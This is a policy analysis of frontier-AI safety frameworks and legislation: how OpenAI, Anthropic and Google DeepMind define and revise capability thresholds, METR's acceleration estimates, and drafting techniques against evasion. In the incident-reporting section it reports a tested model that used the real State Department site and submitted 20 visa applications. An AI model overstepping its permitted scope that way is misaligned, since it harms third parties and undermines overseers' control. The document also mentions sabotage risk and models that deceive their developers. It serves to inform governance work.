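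It is unclear which document was binding in February. Nolan reported the Midas Project's claim that SB 53, in force since January, had made the commitments in the Preparedness Framework binding. In July, Nolan described the same framework as voluntary. The Frontier Governance Framework is undated. Its current text must be from after October 2025, because it refers to the OpenAI Foundation, a name the company's non-profit parent adopted that month. It could have appeared before or after the release of GPT-5.3-Codex.

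If OpenAI had already adopted it by then, the Midas Project's case under SB 53 is much harder to make, because the disputed clause is in the Preparedness Framework. The group could still point to OpenAI's statement that the two frameworks "together describe" its practices, or argue that the company made misleading statements about its compliance, which SB 53 also prohibits. If OpenAI adopted it later, the Preparedness Framework was the obvious candidate for the framework the law required.

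### The missing third version

In version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. It did not update it before releasing Astra. On 18 August, when it already suspected that Astra was Critical, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that a rewrite was under way.

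OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In it, OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to codify such practices. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, gave an overview of OpenAI's safeguards from research to release. By early December, OpenAI did not appear to have published a third version of the Preparedness Framework, and the clause it had called ambiguous in February still had its original wording.

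## Capability thresholds at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has published two versions of its Preparedness Framework since 2023. Over about the same period, Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind four of its Frontier Safety Framework. Frequent revision lets a company correct bad wording, but it also lets the company move a threshold that one of its models is approaching.

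The current texts are version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Anthropic calls its policy voluntary and, like OpenAI, deals with SB 53's definitions in a separate document.

### Automating an entry-level researcher

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024, because a model that speeds up AI development could lead to dangerous abilities faster than anyone can test for them. In March 2025 the company split the threshold into two levels. A model reached the lower level if it could "fully automate entry-level AI research work", and the upper level if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", meaning the growth of training compute adjusted for better algorithms.

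The word "fully" made the lower level hard to meet. A model that did nine-tenths of a junior researcher's job would not have met it, even though a company with such a model might need far fewer junior researchers.

At first Anthropic relied on benchmark tasks to rule out the lower level. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was scoring so high on most of them that they no longer showed what it couldn't do. According to the model's system card, the decision about the lower level rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff about whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and supporting software. None of them thought it could.

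The 16 respondents work with the model, so their unanimous answer is evidence, but it is weak. They all worked for the company that wanted to release the model, and they had to guess what three months of engineering would add. Even if they had been a random sample, zero out of 16 would be consistent with about a sixth of all staff holding the opposite view. Anthropic conceded that month that ruling out the level required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work, which is close to what the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

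### Doubling the rate of progress

Two weeks after that concession, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped the entry-level test. The threshold now concerns AI that can fully automate or "dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic considers it met in either of two situations:

- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five.
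- It observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate, and automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase, so that further acceleration seems likely.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and algorithms that are three times as efficient, which together multiply a model's effective scale by 9. Two normal years multiply it by 81, so doubling the rate means an 81-fold increase in one year. If compute still triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3).

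Researchers would have to speed up by more than progress itself does, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used a simple model in which labour and experimental compute matter about equally, so tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes nine times as much labour. She put the necessary boost to labour at four to nine times initially and perhaps ten times today, because researchers have already used up the easier ideas. Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about 12 times.

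Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold therefore depends on which quantity has to double. The February 2026 text referred to compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", and readers pointed out that this could also mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant progress in overall capabilities. If it had meant productivity, the staff's own estimates would have put the company far past the threshold. The correction looks fair, since the original sentence did say "AI progress".

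In July Anthropic specified that the threshold would not be met if other sources of progress were declining and AI tools only kept the overall pace steady. The company would be moving much faster than it could without AI, but the trend might just continue, and the threshold's stated aim is to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. Anthropic could therefore come to depend on AI for most of its research without meeting the threshold.

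### An estimate of 1.9

The non-profit METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic measuring how much faster the company's models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on an index of capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, included the threshold of 2.

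The answer also depends on method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, which should satisfy the condition on automated research. But the policy's baseline is a period without significant help from AI. If AI was already speeding up research in 2025, METR's baseline was too high and 1.9 is an underestimate.

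Outsiders can check little of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The company's own statements changed within days. In a prospectus for investors, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, in the system card for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, it judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company filed an amended prospectus the next day, stating that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models".

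Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's direction. The policy's wording supports this, because it counts progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress that it observes. But a system card is an awkward place to judge a rate of progress, which is a property of a company's research. Anyone who read only the card would have got the wrong impression. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected to the card's conclusion, noting that METR had published its estimate only a few days earlier.

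An earlier disagreement concerned the same subject. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold".

Anthropic does not have to stop development when the threshold is met, whereas OpenAI is supposed to stop at its Critical level. Anthropic plans to log and analyse all critical development work, run ambitious security projects, assess its models' behaviour systematically and publish risk reports that outsiders review.

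### Google DeepMind's wording

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Version 3.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) defines them as the "minimal set of capabilities" a model needs to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route. The framework has two levels for AI research. A model reaches the first if it can fully automate the work of "any team of researchers" at Google focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. It reaches the second if it "has been used" to accelerate AI development and progress has become substantially faster than in the past.

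"Any team" could mean at least one team or every team, and automating one team's work would be much easier. Google DeepMind's acceleration level has no number, so it is a standard, whereas Anthropic's doubling is closer to a bright-line rule. Google DeepMind's wording, "has been used," describes acceleration that has already happened, so a forecast like Anthropic's in November would not meet the acceleration level.

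In April 2026, Google DeepMind announced lower "tracked capability levels" in certain domains in an update to its post introducing version 3.0 (Google DeepMind, 2025). Anthropic has said that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible for AI research, but it has not added any to its policy.

### Known and novel weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, known as CB-1 and CB-2.

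| | Non-novel weapons (CB-1) | Novel weapons (CB-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the help | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
| How much help | "Significantly help" them make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | "Functionally substitute for" scarce human expertise |
| Scale of the weapon | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

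Somebody has already solved the scientific problem of making a known weapon, so a novice's difficulty is carrying out the work. To make a novel weapon, even a well-funded team would normally have to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists. OpenAI makes much the same distinction between its High and Critical levels.

Anthropic's baseline for judging how much a model helps with novel weapons is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed date, a company could compare each model with the slightly weaker one before it and never find a significant difference.

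The test in Google DeepMind's version 3.0 is whether a model gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough help, in a set of reference scenarios, to add expected harm on a severe scale. It does not separate known from novel weapons. Expected harm depends on how many people might try and how much the model helps each one, so a small improvement for a very large number of users could count. Under Anthropic's wording, the help has to be significant for the people who receive it.

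### Whether novices received significant help

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question. The researchers gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology content. Participants were not taught the techniques.

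| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | No significant difference |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | Just short of statistical significance |
| The same, among those who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | Statistically significant |
| Procedural steps at which the group was ahead | 21 of 22 | 1 of 22 | AI users tended to get further |

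The researchers had chosen completion of the core tasks as the main outcome in advance, and by that measure AI did not help. But the percentages represent only four people who finished in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a large effect. Its confidence interval ranges from AI users being a quarter as likely to finish as the other group to their being 2.6 times as likely.

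Hong and colleagues then pooled the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. They devised this analysis after the trial, and the estimate's range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes 1, which would mean AI had no effect.

Whether a model can "significantly help" under Anthropic's policy is a judgement about danger, which a test of statistical significance cannot settle. The policy refers to making and deploying a weapon, so completion of the procedure is the measure closest to its wording, and the completion results suggest that mid-2025 models gave little help. A group with more than eight weeks might still benefit from getting further through the procedure. An evaluator who chose completion would probably place those models below the threshold, but one who chose progress through the steps could use results from the same 153 participants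 to argue that the models had reached it.

The participants also differed slightly from the people the policy describes, because most were still undergraduates. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

### Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the non-novel threshold, without waiting for a trial to show that novices succeed. The company's policy for such models calls for filters on dangerous requests, checks on users who are exempt from the filters, and stronger security.

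In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold for novel weapons. Part of the evidence came from an exercise in which teams used the model on two research scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare earths. The passages that Mowshowitz quotes from the system card point in different directions:

- Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5.
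- Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model.
- No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model overestimated how novel its ideas were and relied on studies of only superficial relevance.

Mythos 5.2 is a large improvement when measured by time saved. It did worse on judgement and feasibility, which matter more for deciding whether a model can replace a leading specialist. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision but wanted to know what result would have led to a different decision. He also doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

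### Definitions edited as a model approached

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic changed its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security standard. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the people it was meant to stop. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not they worked for a state. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3.

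Anthropic called the change minor. It reasoned that the biological danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one by getting around its safeguards than through employee theft. Few employees could steal the model anyway. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied at the time that Anthropic had quietly lowered its requirements at the last minute so it could meet them.

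Anthropic may well be right about the size of the risk. But its reasoning did not depend on anything new about Opus 4, and Anthropic could have applied it when it first wrote the standard. The edit let the company declare that it met ASL-3 without protecting the model from some of its own staff. The edit was therefore a retreat, though perhaps one with little practical effect.

Before the much broader February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It argues that if careful companies paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It promises to delay development mainly when it has a clear lead, or when it has strong evidence that all its competitors have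 contained the risk but has not yet done so itself.

Chris Painter of METR told TIME that without fixed tripwires, the danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Anthropic's argument about competition is serious, but the rewrite lets the company keep building a model without being able to show that it is safe enough, which the old promise ruled out. Anthropic made this change openly and accepted new duties in return, including risk reports that METR could review.

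A smaller edit in May 2026 is harder to classify. In version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold for novel weapons covered models that could significantly help expert-backed teams make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Anthropic lowered the scale of harm to that of COVID-19, which broadened the definition. It also required that a model be able to substitute for a leading specialist, rather than only provide significant help, which narrowed it. Anthropic said the new text would "better track the threat model of concern".

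The narrower half of the May wording may have affected the judgement on Mythos 5.2. A model that saves a team of experts about three weeks of work arguably helps them significantly, even if its ideas are too weak to replace a specialist's. That kind of help no longer counts under the May wording. The older wording might not have covered Mythos 5.2 either, because it applied only to far deadlier weapons.

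## Drafting techniques against evasion

A legislature may take years to amend a statute, while a company can rewrite its own safety thresholds at any time, so legislators and regulators look for wording that companies can't easily design around. Most of their techniques are older than AI and come from tax law and export controls.

### General anti-avoidance clauses

Canada's Income Tax Act has had a general anti-avoidance rule, section 245, since 1988. The rule lets the government cancel a tax benefit even if the taxpayer complied with every specific provision. It applies when somebody arranges a transaction largely to gain a tax benefit and the government establishes that the result is a "misuse" or "abuse" of the provisions they relied on.

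In *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023), the Supreme Court of Canada applied the clause to a deal built around a definition. A struggling company had about C$90 million in unused losses and other deductions. It would have lost most of their value after an "acquisition of control", meaning that somebody had acquired enough votes to elect the board. An investment firm therefore bought rights to most of the equity but not a majority of the votes, and used a contract to get much of the influence that a majority would have given it. The court ruled that the deal defeated the purpose of the restriction and refused the deductions.

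In 2005 the same court sided with Canada Trustco against the government. The mortgage company had bought trailers and leased them back to the seller to claim depreciation, and the court said that taxpayers get the benefit of the doubt when abuse is unclear. By 2023 the government had won four of the six cases the court had decided on the clause.

A similar clause in an AI rule would probably cover the household robot relabelled "for hotels". It would be less useful against Nvidia's H20, because the Bureau of Industry and Security apparently expected companies to sell chips below its limits. US export regulations already forbid any action taken "with intent to evade" them, but the Bureau is not known to have treated a chip designed to fit the published limits as evasion. Such a clause also suits tax better, because a government can collect unpaid tax years later with interest but cannot recall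 model weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

A narrower clause can target one known manoeuvre, as the AI Act's wording on short delays does in the police ban. The EU's Digital Markets Act, a 2022 law on large online platforms, forbids companies to "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" their services to stay below its size thresholds. SB 53 has no such clause for training compute. Adding one would help if several companies deliberately divided a training run among themselves, though the state would still have to prove their motive.

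### Catch-all controls and letters

An export list cannot name every item that might help build a missile. Since the early 1990s, US regulations have therefore also required a licence for unlisted goods if the exporter knows that they are for certain weapons programmes. An ordinary pump can need a licence for one customer but not another. Redesigning the pump does not avoid the requirement, because the control depends on how the pump will be used.

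Rules that depend on the seller knowing the end use are weak when the seller does not know it or prefers not to. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in early December that he had been unaware of chips being diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Representative Brian Mast accused him of "very willful blindness". That is only an accusation, but the difference between ignorance and willful blindness matters legally because the regulations count deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge. The Bureau's November 2026 rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Malaysia or Singapore even if the seller knows of no Chinese customer, which suggests that the Bureau did not want to rely on sellers' knowledge alone.

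The same regulations let the Bureau tell companies "individually by specific notice" that they need a licence. It sent Nvidia a letter of this kind about the A100 and H100 in August 2022, six weeks before it published its first limits on AI chips, and used another to restrict the H20 in 2025. A letter takes effect immediately and can cover a product that complies with every published limit.

It also gives officials wide discretion. In May 2025 the Bureau told leading suppliers of chip-design software, including Synopsys and Cadence, that they needed licences to sell to China. It withdrew the requirement less than six weeks later, while the United States and China were carrying out a trade deal, although the software was still just as useful for designing chips. Competitors and customers may learn of a letter only if the company that received it tells them, and Congress has exempted most export-control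 decisions from the usual court review of agency action.

### Presumptions and alternative tests

A rebuttable presumption lets a regulator act on a rough indicator and makes the company prove that its case is different. The AI Act's 10²⁵ threshold and the January 2025 rule on chip factories both work this way. The chip rule presumes that an advanced chip is restricted. As first written, it let a factory rebut that presumption if, for example, an approved packaging company attested that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors.

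Requiring a company to prove that its product falls outside the rule helps when the company has the evidence and the regulator does not. But honest designers have to pay for the proof, and the rule must also define what counts as proof. A designer can work around that definition too, for example by aiming for 29 billion transistors when the limit is 30 billion.

Rule-makers can also join several tests with "or", so that a product is covered if it meets any one of them. The 2023 chip rule did this with speed and density, so dividing a fast chip into smaller ones was no longer enough to avoid it. However, each new test also covers some harmless products, which is partly why the Bureau needed an exclusion for gaming cards. Each test also gives companies another threshold to design around, as Nvidia did with three chips that fell just under three different thresholds.

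Joining criteria with "or" also does little to broaden a definition that adds further requirements with "and". The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (AGORA, 2024), a Senate bill, covered models that were either general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology and hacking, but only if they were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and were "accessible to users in the United States". The compute threshold would have excluded a small model specialised in biology, and the access requirement might have excluded a powerful model that a developer used only in its own tests.

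### Duties to report before harm

Reporting duties can cover near misses as well as injuries. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026, none of which the department processed. Because nobody was hurt, SB 53 would probably not have required a report unless the model had also deceived Anthropic, but the company told the government anyway.

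The White House's AI task force then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. This instruction is much broader than SB 53, but "incident" could mean almost anything, and the task force still had to assign an official to design a reporting process. That work can take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, and *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that the definition of a reportable incident was still unsettled four years later.

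The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft from June 2026, proposed a definition that required no actual harm. But it left out models that deceive their developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft would have removed SB 53's main obstacle to reporting a loss of control, but it would also have dropped the category that best fit the Hugging Face breach.

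The EU's experience suggests that companies resolve doubts about a definition differently from case to case. OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report an incident in May involving RubyGems, a library of code packages, and suggests that legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. LawAI wants regulators to interpret the reporting duty in light of its purpose. That would bring in more reports but leave companies less certain about where the duty ends.

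### Powers to update

Even a well-drafted definition becomes outdated, and many laws therefore provide for changing it. They differ in whether an agency can make the change or only recommend it.

| What can change | Who decides | Used by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III | European Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object | Apparently not |
| The EU's 10²⁵ compute threshold | The same | Apparently not |
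| The EU's banned practices | Commission reviews them yearly, Parliament and the member states legislate | Yes, two bans added in July 2026 |
| SB 53's definitions of covered models and developers | California's Department of Technology recommends, the legislature decides | No, first recommendations due 1 January 2027 |
| US limits on AI chips | Bureau of Industry and Security | Yes, several times since 2022 |

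Under Article 7 of the AI Act, the Commission can add a use to Annex III only if it falls within one of the eight existing areas and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. If companion chatbots turned out to harm lonely teenagers, the Commission probably could not add them, because none of the areas covers companionship. Its power over the compute threshold is better suited to the problem. Article 51 requires it to amend the figure when necessary and lists algorithmic improvements as a reason, so the Commission could change the threshold if developers needed less compute for the same ability.

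The bans on intimate images and child sexual abuse material needed ordinary legislation and did not come from the Commission's yearly review. They passed quickly by EU standards, partly because a bill to amend the Act was already under way.

In California, the first recommendations on SB 53's definitions are due on the same day as the state's first public summary of incidents, a date the law firm ZwillGen also gives. The department making them will therefore have little published evidence from the law to use. SB 53's findings, reproduced by AGORA, already state that smaller developers, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

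ARI, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that copying this arrangement into federal law would make updating harder, because California passes hundreds of bills a year, whereas Congress can take years even over changes that most members want. It wants a federal agency to be able to adjust which models, developers and incidents the law covers. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes a compromise in which Congress writes a general definition and an agency maintains a more technical one under it. Congress would have kept more control under a 2025 Senate bill, which would have let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition but required Congress to approve it before it took effect, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

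### The case against breadth

People should be able to find out what a law forbids before they act. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the US Supreme Court struck down a catch-all clause at the end of a list of violent crimes. The clause covered any crime that "otherwise involves" a serious potential risk of physical injury, and judges could not apply it consistently. The case concerned a prison sentence, and courts tolerate more vagueness in civil rules for businesses. Still, a clause on "other harms of comparable severity", like the one in SB 1047, would invite a similar challenge.

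Uncertainty can also deter useful work. A university that might be liable for "unreasonably dangerous" research may cancel a safe project because it can't afford a lawsuit. CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) says that California's governor vetoed SB 1047 over concerns that it was too broadly written. CCIA represents technology companies, which have an interest in narrow laws, but the concern also applies to small developers and researchers, who usually have fewer lawyers to tell them which legal risks they can ignore.

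Broad powers also give officials something to bargain with, as the letters on chip-design software suggest. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, wants any power to restrict a model to come with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Narrow drafting does not remove the influence of lobbying, because companies have a reason to lobby the people who write a fixed definition, just as they can lobby an agency with wide discretion. In October 2026, Anthropic circulated its own draft federal bill to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than a bill already before Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic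 wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). An Anthropic spokesperson described the proposal as "sensible policies".

Broad reporting duties can produce so many reports that the important ones are hard to find. US financial firms filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 fiscal year, partly because failing to report can cost a bank far more than reporting too much. California is unlikely to receive a comparable number because there are only a few frontier developers, but automated agents can produce many small incidents. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* focuses more on quality and warns that the reports could turn into "routine filings and formal checklists".

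Two think-tank reports from late 2026 draw different lessons from the state laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The Carnegie Endowment's November report, by Ziosi and others, also values flexibility but puts more weight on the government's ability to verify what companies disclose. It calls for California to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents, and it treats how to sort incident reports as a design problem.

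The 2022 chip rule supports the American Enterprise Institute's point, since its link test became obsolete within a year. The Hugging Face breach supports Carnegie's, since California officials thought the reporting duty did not cover it. Arnold and Llerena proposed a broad duty to send short reports. Combining that duty with narrower grounds for penalties or for blocking a model would address much of both concerns.

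### The three federal bills

Disagreements over definitions can seem minor but have often stopped legislation, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In early December 2026, Congress was considering three major frontier-AI proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
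|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Revised bill | Introduced 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| What a model needs | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Must meet government safety standards |

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. It also sorted developers into three tiers. A "large" developer needed more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending of a specified kind, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The figures for a "very large" developer were $5 billion and $10 billion. Counting spending improves on SB 53's revenue test, but because the bill joined the two conditions with "and", a start-up that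 had spent $5 billion and sold nothing would not have counted as large.

The July bill's definition of catastrophic risk was close to California's, with almost the same figures and the same limit to a single incident. One important difference was that its listed causes included helping to develop or release a "cyber weapon", even under human direction, if the help was not otherwise publicly available. That could have covered a criminal gang's use of a model to attack a power grid, which SB 53 may miss. The June draft had gone further by not requiring a single incident, but the July bill restored that limit.

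The reporting duty in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) was broad. Three of the four kinds of incident that triggered a report required no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that the Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Developers would otherwise have been judged partly by a standard, because the Act defined acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Honest experts could easily disagree about whether a model met that standard, since they would have to weigh benefits such as new medicines against a small chance of mass death.

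The definition of a covered model matters more in Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act because a covered model could not be released without approval. Schiff's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, says the bill targets the "most advanced" and "most dangerous" development. These usually overlap, but a small model distilled from a large one could be dangerous without being among the most advanced.

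The SAFE AI Act has the broadest scope. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the Act would create emergency powers over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", with no numerical threshold. Hashim and colleagues add that developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This rule fits the Hugging Face breach well because the attack was unintended and their description of the rule includes no minimum number of deaths.

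The bill would also have evaluators test models before "internal or external deployment". That should cover many unreleased models, but a developer might argue that an evaluation is not a deployment. OpenAI could make a similar argument about the misalignment clause in its framework.

The bill's most unusual provision would let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre require companies to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. Inputs such as chips are fairly easy to count, but growth in capabilities is harder to measure. METR's estimates for Anthropic varied so widely that a company limited to doubling its rate of progress could have been well inside the bound or far outside it, depending on the method. The regulator would therefore need to specify how to measure growth as well as set the limit. Most of the bill's measures would begin 18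 months after it became law. Representative Don Beyer, one of its sponsors, was still asking experts for comments on the text in November.
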